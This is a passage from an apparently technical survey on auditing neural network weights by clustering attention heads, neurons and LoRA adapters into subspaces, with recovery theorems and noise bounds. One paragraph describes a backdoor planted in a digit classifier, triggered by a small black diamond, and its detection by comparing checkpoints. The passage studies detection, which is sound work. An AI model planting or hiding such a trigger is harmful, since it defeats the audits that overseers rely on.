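R(Δ) is the rotation for that distance, and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length. The symmetries leave ρ unchanged, but two heads with identical subspaces can have different values of ρ. Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head acts as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. The rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74 in four RoPE models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The ten strongest induction heads always had low values of ρ, but so did many heads that were not induction heads.

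Bento suggests extending this to a fuller signature for each head, with the eigenvalues of QᵀK, the singular values of OV and the size of the commutator of the two products. Reversing the sign of O would still go undetected, because it changes none of the three. It could be detected from the eigenvalues of OV, which all change sign.

Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each pair. Their key and value subspaces are therefore identical, with an affinity of 1 whatever the heads do. A clustering algorithm would recover these groups perfectly, but the groups would not show which heads have similar functions. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that shared matrices produced many ties in the small model Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, and they left it out of part of their analysis. *Dead-Direction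 Conditioners* (2026) shows for rotations that sharing also reduces the symmetry, because all the query matrices in a group have to change together. The simplest remedy is to count each shared matrix once and compare individual heads only by their query and output subspaces.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, compresses the residual stream through one shared matrix before forming the keys and values. Except for a separate part of the keys that encodes position, all the heads' key and value subspaces therefore lie inside one larger subspace. They will overlap more than random subspaces of the full stream, so an auditor needs a different baseline for chance overlap.

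Before each attention layer, the model normalises the stream vector and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Doubling a gain and halving the matching columns of Q, K and V leaves the function unchanged but changes the subspaces their rows span. In two dimensions, for example, a query row (1, 1) with gains of 1 and 1 is equivalent to a row (½, 1) with gains of 2 and 1, but the rows lie at 45 and 63 degrees to the first axis. An auditor should therefore multiply the gains into Q, K and V before computing any spans.

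LayerNorm, the normalisation in GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Once the gains are multiplied into Q, its input has no component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so adding any multiple of that direction to a row of Q changes the span but not the function. Subtracting each row's average removes this freedom. RMSNorm, which is more common in recent models, does not subtract the average of the coordinates, so only the gains need correcting for. Yamagiwa and colleagues do not account for normalisation when they compare heads, which they list as a limitation.

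### Neurons as points

Each MLP neuron adds its own term σ(x · a)b to the stream. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, one cannot mix neurons the way M mixes the rows of Q. This difference affects *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses rotations to make models easier to store at low precision. Unlike the value and output matrices, the MLP's weights cannot completely absorb a rotation.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the two simpler symmetries that remain. Reordering the neurons leaves the output unchanged, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the output also stays the same when a neuron's input vector and bias are multiplied by a positive number α and its output vector is divided by α. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GELU,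 for which this rescaling does not preserve the output exactly.

Neither symmetry identifies a subspace, so the auditor must check whether the input vectors of any group of neurons lie near one. This search is well defined because rescaling a vector never moves it out of a subspace. If the input vectors of 200 neurons lay in a ten-dimensional subspace, those neurons would all respond to the same ten numbers computed from the stream. That would be reasonable evidence that they belong together, though they could still use those numbers for different purposes.

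An auditor who wants to cluster neurons by input and output together can scale a and b to unit length, then join them into one vector of 1,536 numbers. Without this scaling, the result for ReLU neurons would depend on the arbitrary choice of α. For example, α = 2 doubles a and halves b, which makes the input half four times as long relative to the output half.

Sparse subspace clustering and thresholding treat a and −a as the same direction, but a ReLU neuron with input vector −a is active exactly when one with input vector a is not (leaving biases aside). In gated neurons, the sign of the gate vector also matters, but the sign of the ungated input vector can be ignored. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a symmetry of the gated MLPs in Llama-style models, which multiplies the ungated input vector by a number and divides the output vector by the same number. Because that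 number can be negative, the sign of the ungated vector has no meaning by itself.

Two ReLU networks can compute the same function even when reordering and rescaling neurons cannot turn one into the other. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that a substantial set of parameter settings has no symmetries beyond these two, but also describes four mechanisms that can create more. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives an example in which a network with two hidden layers computes the same function as a network with one. A clustering of neurons therefore describes one implementation of a function, and another implementation may have different neurons to cluster.

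### Singular vectors as smaller pieces

Treating a head as a single point on the Grassmannian is awkward if the head does several jobs. The SVD divides its value-output map into 64 simpler maps:

OV = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each term reads the stream along one direction vₖ, multiplies the result by the singular value sₖ, and writes it along uₖ. An auditor could pool these directions from all the heads and look for groups that lie near a common subspace. One head could then contribute to several clusters.

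The SVD has to be applied to the products OV and QᵀK, which do not depend on the arbitrary choice of M. The right singular vectors of Q and MQ span the same subspace but generally differ inside it, so clusters of them would depend on M. In a RoPE model, QᵀK gives the attention scores only at distance zero, and each other distance has its own matrix and singular vectors.

Unlike the subspaces, singular vectors can preserve the sign of a head's effect. Negating O turns each pair (uₖ, vₖ) into (−uₖ, vₖ). But the SVD allows both vectors in a pair to change sign together, so only their relative sign is meaningful. An auditor who clusters the read and write directions separately therefore loses both this sign and which read direction goes with which write direction.

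The main drawback of using singular vectors is that they are always perpendicular, while features in superposition are not. Suppose a head reads two features at 60 degrees to each other and writes them with equal strength to perpendicular directions. The singular vectors on the read side point along the features' sum and difference. The sum is 30 degrees from each feature and the difference is 60 degrees from each (ignoring sign), so neither singular vector matches a feature. The two vectors still span the correct plane, which is a reason to look for subspaces instead of interpreting single vectors. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can also rotate their singular vectors far within the plane they span, and the singular vectors with the smallest singular values may be mostly noise.

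MLP matrices are less suitable for this approach because rescaling a single ReLU neuron can change all the singular vectors of the layer's input matrix without changing the function the layer computes.

### Weight differences between fine-tuned models

Fine-tunes of one base model are easier to compare than models trained separately, because ordinary fine-tuning does not shuffle the heads or neurons. Someone could still shuffle them deliberately, or apply a random invertible matrix M to Q and K after fine-tuning, which would fill the weight difference with large changes that don't affect behaviour. In a model without RoPE, comparing the products QᵀK and OV with those of the base model would remove such changes.

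Most work on clustering weight differences uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the base weights and trains a small addition to each matrix. The addition is a product BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, and r is often as small as 8. A determines which r combinations of the input the addition uses, and the columns of B span the subspace that contains its output. The low rank of these differences suits them to Grassmannian methods. Square weight differences of full rank would all have the whole space as their column span, so their spans could not be used to tell them apart.

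*Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation* (Fosse, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) compares adapters for five language tasks using the Grassmann distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared principal angles. The paper proves that if the A matrices have full rank, the distance between two adapters B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ equals the distance between B₁ and B₂, because multiplying B by a full-rank A does not change its column span. The distance therefore takes little compute, but it does not depend on which input directions the adapters respond to. It is also zero between an adapter and its negative, even though researchers subtract weight differences to remove behaviours such as toxicity.

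Even so, the distances made some sense on Llama 3 and Mistral models. Adapters for parsing syntax and for labelling who did what to whom were close together, and summarisation was far from the other tasks. Cosine distance gave a similar picture, but Euclidean distance showed no useful pattern. With only five tasks, this is weak evidence about clustering.

A larger experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, trained 150 rank-8 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on one Wikipedia article and questions about it. The adapters' output subspaces had an average affinity of 0.155, about three times the 0.051 expected of random subspaces. But the whole updates were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0066.

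Pulici and colleagues explain that affinity and cosine measure different things. Affinity compares only the directions the adapters write to. The cosine is high only if the adapters also read similar directions and connect them to the outputs in the same way. Because each A matrix starts from random values and may not move far from them, two adapters that received the same training signal could have a cosine of only about r divided by the input dimension, which averages 0.0018 in this model. A cosine near zero therefore does not show that two adapters learned different things.

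The tiny cosines still varied enough to be useful. Pulici and colleagues grouped the adapters into six clusters using a distance based on the cosine in each layer, and compared the clusters with the articles' six subject areas. The normalised mutual information was 0.51, on a scale from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. Some mismatches were sensible, such as splitting economics into macroeconomics and a group with game theory and welfare. Affinity correlated at only 0.12 with how similar two articles were in meaning.

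When the researchers trained adapters on one article's text with another article's questions, the distances between adapters reflected the text rather than the questions. They also held out 30 articles and, for each, found the nearest adapter among the other 120. In 26 cases, that adapter came from the same subject area as the held-out article, but it was no better than a random adapter at recalling the article's facts. The test was small enough to miss a fairly large benefit, but it suggests that adapters can cluster by the text they were trained on without being useful for the same things.

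### Comparing functions instead of weights

One way around these problems is to compare the functions that the weights compute. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks in which multiplication replaces the usual nonlinearities. Each neuron computes (x · l)(x · r)d, where x is the layer's input, l and r are the neuron's input weight vectors, and d is its output weight vector. Each output of the layer is then a polynomial in the inputs, and one can read its coefficients directly from the weights.

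For example, a network with one neuron can compute x₁x₂ by using the two axes as its input vectors. A network with two neurons can compute the same function as ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Its input vectors lie along the diagonals, so neither of its neurons matches the one in the first network. But the two polynomials have identical coefficients once like terms are collected.

Tensor similarity arranges the coefficients in an array, averages over the order of the inputs so that x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ count as the same term, and takes the cosine between two networks' arrays. It equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, and −1 when one is a negative multiple. The version that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use also measures how well the two networks' outputs agree, on average, over inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian, but it is computed from the weights alone. A recursion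 through the layers avoids building the full array, which would be enormous for a deep network.

One test of tensor similarity used a small classifier of house-number digits. A backdoor added during training made the model answer "9" when an image had a small black diamond in the corner. It worked on 96% of images with the diamond, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. Checkpoints from before and after the backdoor was added were then compared by subtracting the average similarity between the two groups from the average within them. The gap was 0.09 for outputs on clean images, 0.15 for the cosine between raw weights and 0.24 for tensor similarity. Restricting tensor similarity to the output for "9" raised its gap to 0.43. Outputs on images with the diamond gave a larger gap of 0.62, but an auditor would have to know the trigger to compute that.

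This is good evidence that comparing weights alone can detect a change that barely shows on clean inputs. However, the test used checkpoints from before and after the change, and an auditor with only one suspect model would have nothing to compare it with. The method also doesn't work on ordinary transformers, because softmax and the usual MLP nonlinearities are not polynomials. The largest model in the experiments was a two-layer attention-only transformer.

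The value-output map of an ordinary head does fit the method because it is linear. For two heads, the measure reduces to the cosine between their OV matrices, flattened into vectors. This cosine would be −1 for a head and its sign-reversed copy, whereas the affinity of their subspaces is 1. But it covers only what a head writes, not which tokens it attends to, and it gives the most weight to directions with large singular values. An auditor could cluster heads by subspace first and then use this cosine to split each cluster into heads with similar and opposing effects.

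## Recovery theorems and overlapping subspaces

An auditor has no true labels to check a network's clusters against, so low error rates on videos and faces offer little reassurance. A recovery theorem could help because it gives conditions under which an algorithm must find the true groups. The theorems in this section assume noiseless data, where every vector lies exactly in its subspace. Most guarantee that the graph has no false connections, meaning it links only vectors from the same true subspace. Papers on sparse subspace clustering call this the subspace detection property.

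### Independent subspaces

Subspaces are independent if their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. Two distinct lines in a plane are independent, but three are not. The two planes in the six-vector example are not independent either, because 2 + 2 is more than 3.

Sparse subspace clustering makes no false connections between independent subspaces. Suppose a combination of other vectors equals xᵢ and includes some from outside its group. Because the subspaces are independent, the terms from each outside group must add up to zero. Dropping them leaves a combination that still equals xᵢ but has a smaller sum of absolute coefficients, so the method, which minimizes that sum, would not choose the original combination. *On Geometric Analysis of Affine Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Li, You and Vidal, 2018) points out that this holds however unevenly the vectors are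 spread, as long as each group would still span its subspace after losing any one member.

The guarantee for low-rank representation also requires independence. On noiseless data, its coefficient matrix is VVᵀ, the projector onto the row space of the data matrix X. X factors as ΩΞ, where Ω holds a basis for each subspace side by side and Ξ holds each vector's coordinates in its own subspace's basis. Ξ is block-diagonal when the vectors are ordered by group. If the subspaces are independent, the columns of Ω are linearly independent, so X and Ξ have the same row space. The projector onto that space is then block-diagonal too, with a zero for every pair of vectors from different groups. *LoomSC* (2026) gives this derivation and describes a method whose guarantee still depends on independence.

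GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each with a 64-dimensional subspace, but at most 12 such subspaces can be independent in the model's 768 dimensions. Removing the direction that LayerNorm ignores leaves 767 dimensions, enough for only 11. Groups of neurons can likewise be independent only if their dimensions total no more than 768. A network that relies on superposition exceeds that limit, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

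### Inradius and incoherence

Soltanolkotabi and Candès, in *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers*, proved a more general condition for sparse clustering, which compares two numbers. The first, the inradius, measures how well a group of vectors covers its own subspace. For a vector xᵢ, it is the radius of the largest ball within the subspace that fits inside the smallest convex shape containing the other vectors in the group and their negatives. For unit vectors, the inradius is close to 1 if they point in nearly every direction in the subspace, and close to 0 if they leave some direction almost uncovered.

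The incoherence measures how close outside vectors come to one particular direction in the subspace. Let w be the shortest vector in the subspace that solves:

maximise xᵢ · w subject to |xⱼ · w| ≤ 1 for every other xⱼ in the group

Scaled to unit length, w is the dual direction of xᵢ. The incoherence is the largest absolute dot product between this direction and any vector from another group. Sparse clustering links xᵢ only to its own group if:

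incoherence < inradius

By a standard fact about linear programs, the absolute values of the coefficients in the best combination within the group sum to exactly xᵢ · w. If any combination Σ cⱼxⱼ equals xᵢ, including one that uses outside vectors, taking the dot product with w shows that xᵢ · w is at most Σ |cⱼ| |xⱼ · w|. For members of the group, |xⱼ · w| is at most 1. The length of w is at most 1 divided by the inradius, so for outside vectors |xⱼ · w| is at most the incoherence divided by the inradius, which is less than 1. Any combination that uses an outside vector therefore has a larger sum of absolute coefficients than the best one within the group.

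The six-vector example fails this test. With only a₂ and a₃ to cover the first plane, the inradius for a₁ is 0.26. The dual direction for a₁ lies 15 degrees from the shared axis, and its dot product with b₁ gives an incoherence of 0.48. This is larger than the inradius, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Adding the extra vector at 30 degrees in each plane, which corrected a₁'s links, raises the inradius to 0.71 and lowers the incoherence to 0.43.

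An auditor could not check this condition on a real network, because it depends on the true groups. Even when the groups are known, checking it is NP-hard in general, although Soltanolkotabi and Candès give a slightly weaker condition that a computer can check efficiently.

### Conditions on affinity and dimension

To get conditions that involve only a few simple quantities, Soltanolkotabi and Candès assume that the vectors are random. In one version the subspaces are fixed, each has dimension d, and each contains ρd + 1 vectors drawn uniformly from its unit vectors. The sampling density ρ is therefore roughly the number of vectors per dimension. After conversion to the definition of affinity used here, the theorem guarantees no false connections, with high probability, if every pair of subspaces satisfies:

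affinity < c(ρ) √(log ρ) / (4√2 (2 log N + t))

N is the total number of vectors, the logarithms are natural, and raising t makes failure less likely. The constant c(ρ) is positive for ρ above 1 and equals 1/√8 once ρ is large enough, but the paper does not give that threshold density. With c(ρ) = 1/√8 and t = 0, the right-hand side is √(log ρ) / (32 log N).

Heckel and Bölcskei prove a similar result for thresholding. If q, the number of neighbours each vector selects, is at most a sixth of the size of the smallest group, then the graph has no false connections with high probability as long as every pair satisfies:

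affinity ≤ 1 / (15 log N)

The two papers' affinities are described as equal, but their published definitions differ by a factor of √d, so comparing the raw numbers for 16-dimensional subspaces would be off by a factor of four.

The thresholding bound becomes stricter as N grows, although more data ought to make clustering easier. Heckel and Bölcskei explain that the guarantee covers every vector, and a larger collection is more likely to contain one that lies close to another group's subspace.

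If the subspaces are random as well, Soltanolkotabi and Candès show that in n dimensions the incoherence is very probably at most √(6 log N / n), while every inradius is at least c(ρ)√(log ρ / 2d). The incoherence is sure to be below the inradius if the first of these bounds is below the second, which gives a limit on the dimension:

d < c(ρ)² n log ρ / (12 log N)

If ρ is greater than e^(d/2), d/2 takes the place of log ρ, so adding ever more vectors eventually stops helping.

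### Why subspaces that intersect can be separated

An earlier condition from Elhamifar and Vidal required the cosine of the first principal angle to be less than 1/√d at best. Two subspaces that share even one direction always violate this condition because their first cosine is 1. The condition depends on the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, even if no vectors in the data point in those directions.

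Suppose two ten-dimensional subspaces share three dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular. Their affinity is √0.3, or 0.55. A random vector in either subspace has on average 30% of its squared length in the shared part, and there is essentially no chance that it lies entirely there. The root-mean-square dot product of two random unit vectors is 1/√10, or 0.32, if they come from the same subspace and 0.17 if they come from different ones. For any two subspaces of equal dimension, the ratio of the second number to the first is the affinity. A vector's nearest neighbours can therefore still come from its own group if the group has enough members.

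Vectors in or near the intersection remain a problem, and *Consistent line clustering using geometric hypergraphs* (2025) notes that clustering becomes harder when there are many of them. A vector that lies exactly in two subspaces has no single correct group. In a network, this could be a neuron that responds to a direction two components share, and an auditor may especially want to understand such neurons.

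### When one group splits into several

The clusters are certain to be correct only if the graph has no false connections and each group forms a single connected piece. A graph that joins the vectors of each group in separate pairs has no false connections, but it would be almost useless for clustering. If one group breaks into two pieces, spectral clustering may report them as two clusters, or may merge other groups to keep the total at K.

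*Graph Connectivity in Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Wang, Wang and Singh, 2016) summarizes the known connectivity results for the sparse method. Groups of up to three dimensions stay connected if the vectors are in general position, but there is a counterexample in four dimensions. General position means that any d or fewer vectors from a d-dimensional group are linearly independent.

For noiseless data, a simple repair is to compute the span of each connected piece and merge the pieces whose spans are identical. In general position, no vector is a combination of fewer than d others from its group, so each piece contains enough vectors to span the whole subspace, and pieces of the same group have the same span. Wang and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the right clusters if the graph has no false connections and no two true subspaces are identical. With noise, the estimated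 spans would never match exactly, so the algorithm would need some tolerance.

Heckel and Bölcskei prove that thresholding recovers the clusters exactly if q is also at least 18(12π)^(d−1) log n, where n is now the size of the largest group. Since q can be no more than a sixth of the smallest group, two-dimensional groups would need about 43,500 vectors each, and three-dimensional groups about 2.2 million. Both are far more than a whole layer of GPT-2 small contains. They attribute this steep growth to their method of proof, because the number of neighbours required does not seem to rise with dimension in their simulations.

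Heckel, Agustsson and Bölcskei (2014), in *Neighborhood Selection for Thresholding-Based Subspace Clustering*, choose q from the data. They link each vector to just enough neighbours to reproduce it exactly, which is d neighbours for random vectors in a d-dimensional group. Their theorem guarantees correct clusters if affinity is under the same limit, there are at least six vectors per dimension, and d is at least a constant times log n. However, the constant grows with d, and if it is as large as in the longer paper, no dimension satisfies the last condition.

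### The conditions at a transformer's scale

The table applies the guarantees against false connections to the neuron input vectors of one MLP layer. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer in 768 dimensions, and Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer in 4,096 dimensions. The calculations assume groups of 256 neurons, or 12 groups per layer in GPT-2 small and 56 in Llama-3.1-8B. They use the most favourable value for every constant. The figures for sparse clustering with fixed subspaces are for 16-dimensional groups.

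| | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total dimension of independent groups | 768 | 4,096 |
| Highest affinity allowed, sparse clustering | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Highest affinity allowed, thresholding | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Typical affinity of random 16-dimensional subspaces | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Largest dimension allowed for random subspaces, sparse clustering | none | 13 |

Random d-dimensional subspaces in n dimensions typically have an affinity of √(d/n). For subspaces the size of GPT-2 small's heads, this is 0.29, about 35 times the thresholding limit for one layer's neurons. By Yamagiwa and colleagues' approximation, the standard deviation of the projection kernel is only about 0.11, so nearly all random pairs have an affinity between 0.28 and 0.30.

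Training might push components further apart than random ones, but only while there is room. Consider L subspaces of dimension d, and add up their projectors. The sum has trace Ld, so its squared entries must total at least (Ld)²/n. Those squared entries also equal the sum of the projection kernels over all pairs, counting each subspace paired with itself. It follows that:

average squared affinity between different subspaces ≥ (Ld/n − 1) / (L − 1)

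For 144 subspaces of 64 dimensions, the right-hand side is exactly 1/13. At least one pair of heads must therefore have query subspaces with an affinity of 0.277 or more, regardless of how the model was trained. The same bound applies to the key, value and output subspaces. Random subspaces come close to this minimum.

By the same inequality, at the scale of a GPT-2 small layer, groups of equal dimension can satisfy the thresholding theorem's limit only if their dimensions total no more than about 4% above 768, which excludes nearly all superposition. The limit also excludes intersections, because two groups of dimension d that share one direction have an affinity of at least √(1/d), and d would have to be at least about 14,500 for that to be low enough.

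The random-subspace theorem does not cover any subspace dimension in GPT-2 small. Its upper bound on the incoherence is 0.2505, while its lower bound on the inradius never exceeds 0.18, regardless of the dimension or the number of neurons per group. A looser version, which accepts a higher risk of failure, raises the maximum inradius bound to 0.2500, which is still just below the incoherence bound.

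In the Llama layer, the random-subspace theorem covers groups of up to 13 dimensions, or 21 in its looser version. But 56 groups of 13 dimensions total only 728 of the 4,096 available, and random subspaces are independent when their dimensions total no more than those available. The simpler theorem about independent subspaces therefore already applies, up to 73 dimensions per group. The random-subspace theorem adds something only when the total exceeds 4,096, which leaves fewer than 3.5 neurons per dimension. Its main version then allows at most five dimensions per group, and for groups that small its bound on the probability of failure is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

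*Subspace Clustering of Subspaces* (Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, 2025) gives the relevant theorem for grouping whole heads. It assumes that all the subspaces in a cluster contain exactly the same shared part, and that each also has a private part. With R clusters and K subspaces, there are R + K parts in total. If each cluster has at least α members, one of the theorem's two conditions is that any R + K + 1 − α/2 of these parts are linearly independent. If GPT-2 small's 144 query subspaces formed two clusters of 72, any 111 of the 146 parts would have to be linearly independent in 768 dimensions, which is possible only if the heads in each cluster share at least 59 of their 64 dimensions. With 12 clusters of 12, the condition can hold only if the heads in each cluster have identical query subspaces.

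One guarantee does suit a transformer's dimensions. Heckel and Bölcskei classify a vector as an outlier, belonging to no group, if its largest absolute dot product with any other vector is below √(6 log N / n). This cutoff is 0.25 for GPT-2 small's layer. They prove that the rule very probably catches every outlier and keeps every member of a group, provided that the outliers point in random directions and no group has more than n / (6 log N) dimensions. The limit is 15 dimensions in GPT-2 small and 71 in Llama-3.1-8B, regardless of how the subspaces overlap. An auditor could use the rule to set aside neurons that training has barely moved from their random starting weights, but it does not sort the remaining neurons into groups.

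### Success beyond the guarantees

All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a layer that violates them may still cluster correctly. Soltanolkotabi and Candès tested the sparse method on two ten-dimensional subspaces in 200 dimensions, with 200 random vectors in each. The graph had no false connections when the subspaces shared up to three dimensions. Spectral clustering still made almost no errors when they shared six, where the affinity is at least 0.77, far above the theorem's limit of about 0.009 for data of that size. When Heckel and Bölcskei repeated the experiment, thresholding did slightly worse than the sparse method but still worked for moderate intersections.

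In another test, the sparse method made no errors on three 20-dimensional subspaces in 40 dimensions, with an affinity of 0.9 between the closest pair and about three vectors per dimension. It also produced a clear gap in the eigenvalues for ten random 30-dimensional subspaces in 50 dimensions, where any two must share at least ten dimensions. A graph built from VVᵀ, the noiseless form of low-rank representation, had no detectable gap. Soltanolkotabi and Candès estimate that their limit on dimension for random subspaces is eight to ten times stricter than their simulations suggest is necessary.

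These results make it plausible that clustering could work on a transformer layer, but the simulations used at most 200 dimensions and random vectors that fit the theorems' assumptions. *Consistent line clustering using geometric hypergraphs* notes that much of the theory concerns the quality of the graph or of the estimated subspaces rather than the exact point at which correct clustering becomes possible. For a layer of GPT-2 small, the thresholding guarantee holds only up to an affinity of 0.008, and no theorem establishes how far above that the method would keep working.

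### Whether trained neurons fit the assumptions

The theorems about affinity and random subspaces assume that each group's vectors are equally likely to point in any direction within their subspace. This is probably false for trained neurons. Their weights start out random and spread over the whole stream, so any low-dimensional groups form because training moves neurons towards useful directions, and it is likely to move more neurons towards some directions than others.

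Heckel and Bölcskei assume the vectors are evenly spread, partly because the correct grouping is otherwise unclear. If the vectors in a plane bunch around two directions, one could reasonably call them one group or two. Bunching also weakens the sparse method's guarantee. With two tight bunches 10 degrees apart, the inradius is only about 0.09, so an outside vector can break the condition without being very close to the dual direction.

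Uneven spread doesn't always ruin the results. Pixel brightness is never negative, so photographs of one person occupy only a small part of the subspace they span, yet the sparse method sorted most of them correctly. An auditor could also check for unevenness after clustering. If a cluster's vectors are evenly spread over d dimensions, its first d singular values are roughly equal and the rest are zero. But the auditor learns little about the true groups from this check unless the clusters are already right.

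Even perfect recovery would only show which vectors share a subspace, and no theorem connects that subspace to a function. Replacing every neuron's output vector with a random one would leave the clusters of input vectors unchanged but change what the layer computes. The closest theoretical work may be *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025), which adapts the sparse-clustering theorem to Jacobians, the matrices of a function's partial derivatives. In that work, each subspace corresponds to a latent variable, a hidden factor behind the data, so recovering the subspace reveals more than geometry. But a nonlinear network's Jacobian varies with the input, so an auditor would have to choose inputs to evaluate it.

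## Noise and interference in trained weights

Trained weights are very unlikely to be noiseless. In theorems about noisy data, each observed vector is xᵢ = yᵢ + zᵢ, where yᵢ has length 1 and lies in one of the subspaces, and zᵢ is noise. In a photograph, noise comes from shadows or the camera. But an auditor reads a network's parameters exactly, so noise in weights has to mean whatever part of them does not belong to a functional component.

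### Where the noise comes from

Neurons usually start from independent random weights. If the changes from training lie in a low-dimensional subspace, what remains of the starting values is almost exactly the kind of noise that most theorems assume. The amount of noise varies between matrices. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) notes that attention output matrices stay closer to their random starting values than other matrices do. An auditor who has the base model can remove this noise from a fine-tuned model by subtracting the base weights.

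Training is also random, because it depends on the chance selection and order of examples. Under plain gradient descent, each update to a neuron's input vector is a combination of the stream vectors that reached the layer. All the neurons in the layer receive the same stream vectors, so a chance run of unusual examples pushes many of their input vectors in related directions, and the resulting noise is not independent across neurons.

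Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few levels. If the levels are evenly spaced and cover three standard deviations on either side of zero, the typical rounding error is about 12% of a typical weight with 16 levels (4 bits) and about 0.7% with 256 levels (8 bits). These errors are bounded and roughly independent, so they are fairly easy to analyse.

Interference weights are the hardest to treat as noise. They can be as large as useful weights, and they arise from the geometry the auditor is trying to recover, in which features share directions.

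### Guarantees for noisy sparse clustering

With noise, a vector no longer equals a short combination of its companions. The noisy form of sparse subspace clustering therefore uses the Lasso, a regression method that penalises both the error and the size of the coefficients:

minimise ‖cᵢ‖₁ + (λ/2) ‖xᵢ − Xcᵢ‖² subject to cᵢᵢ = 0

A larger λ demands a closer fit. Wang and Xu (2013), in *Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering*, prove a guarantee that covers any noise, including noise chosen by an adversary. Let δ be the length of the longest noise vector, r the inradius and μ the incoherence, and suppose for simplicity that r and μ are the same for every group. For a suitable λ, the graph has no false connections if μ is less than r and:

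δ ≤ r(r − μ) / (2 + 7r)

Without noise, this reduces to the earlier condition that the incoherence must be below the inradius. Tsakiris and Vidal (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Subspace Clustering with Missing Entries*, loosen the limit to:

δ < (r − μ) / 6

In the ideal case, where r is 1 and μ is 0, the noise can be at most 11% as long as the signal under the first condition and 17% under the second. The limits are much lower for realistic groups. For 256 random vectors in 16 dimensions, the theorems guarantee an inradius of only about 0.10. If the groups are perfectly separated, this gives limits of 0.4% and 1.7%, so rounding to 8 bits would add too much noise for the first condition but not the second. The true limits are probably higher, since Tsakiris and Vidal call this bound on the inradius overly pessimistic for realistic sizes.

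The limits are strict because an adversary could point all the noise towards another group's subspace. Random noise spreads over every dimension, so only about 14% of a random vector's length in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream falls within any given 16-dimensional subspace. For random noise, Wang and Xu prove that the tolerable level grows roughly as n^(1/4)/√d, where n is the dimension of the surrounding space and d is the dimension of the subspaces. If n is large enough, the tolerable noise can be much longer than the signal.

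The guarantee for arbitrary noise holds if at least one split of the vectors into signal and noise meets the condition, and the user does not have to know the split. This is helpful for weights because an auditor could not say in advance which part of a neuron is noise. However, the range of λ that works depends on r, μ and δ, none of which the auditor knows.

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues recommend a λ of about √d in this notation. Since d is unknown, they run a preliminary regression for each vector and estimate d from the sum of its absolute coefficients. They tested the choice of λ on 22 random subspaces of 10 to 200 dimensions each in a 2,000-dimensional space, with five vectors per subspace dimension. The noise was 30% as long as the signal. With λ near √d, the 600 vectors they checked had no false connections and about d/2 correct ones each. This is encouraging because the scale is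 close to a transformer's and the subspaces' dimensions added up to 2,200, too many for the subspaces to be independent. But the vectors were evenly spread and the noise was random.

### One budget for affinity and noise

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues' theorem also lowers the permitted affinity as noise increases, but it contains constants that they do not specify. Heckel and Bölcskei give an explicit version for thresholding. They assume independent Gaussian noise with a typical length of σ. As before, q can be at most a sixth of the size of the smallest group. The graph then has no false connections, with high probability, if every pair of subspaces satisfies:

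affinity + σ(1 + σ) √(d/n) / √(log N) ≤ 1 / (15 log N)

The right-hand side is the same limit as without noise, but it now applies to overlap and noise together. N is again the number of vectors. For the 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small, the limit is 0.0083. The table shows how much of this limit noise uses up if the groups have 16 dimensions.

| Noise level σ | Budget used by noise | Highest affinity allowed |
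|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0083 |
| 0.007 (8-bit rounding) | 0.0004 | 0.0079 |
| 0.05 | 0.0027 | 0.0056 |
| 0.12 (4-bit rounding) | 0.0068 | 0.0015 |
| 0.20 | 0.0122 | none |

Noise alone uses up the budget when σ reaches about 0.14, or 0.27 in the larger Llama-3.1-8B layer. Overlap between subspaces is still the bigger obstacle, because random subspaces of this size in GPT-2 small have an affinity 17 times the budget.

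Heckel and Bölcskei point out that the theorem permits "massive noise", longer than the signal, if the subspaces have few enough dimensions. With 3,072 vectors and noise as long as the signal, the theorem would require about 7,200 stream dimensions for each dimension of a group. Neither model has that many, so even one-dimensional groups would not qualify.

The method itself probably tolerates far more noise than this. The dot product of two noisy vectors has four parts:

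xᵢ · xⱼ = yᵢ · yⱼ + yᵢ · zⱼ + zᵢ · yⱼ + zᵢ · zⱼ

For two members of a 16-dimensional group, the first part is typically 1/√16, or 0.25. If σ is 1, the other three together are typically about 0.06. If the 12 groups of 256 neurons are perpendicular to one another, a neuron's dot product with its 13th-closest neighbor in its own group is roughly 0.5, while its dot product with the closest of the 2,816 neurons outside the group is about 0.22. Thresholding would very likely link the right neurons at a noise level seven times the theorem's limit.

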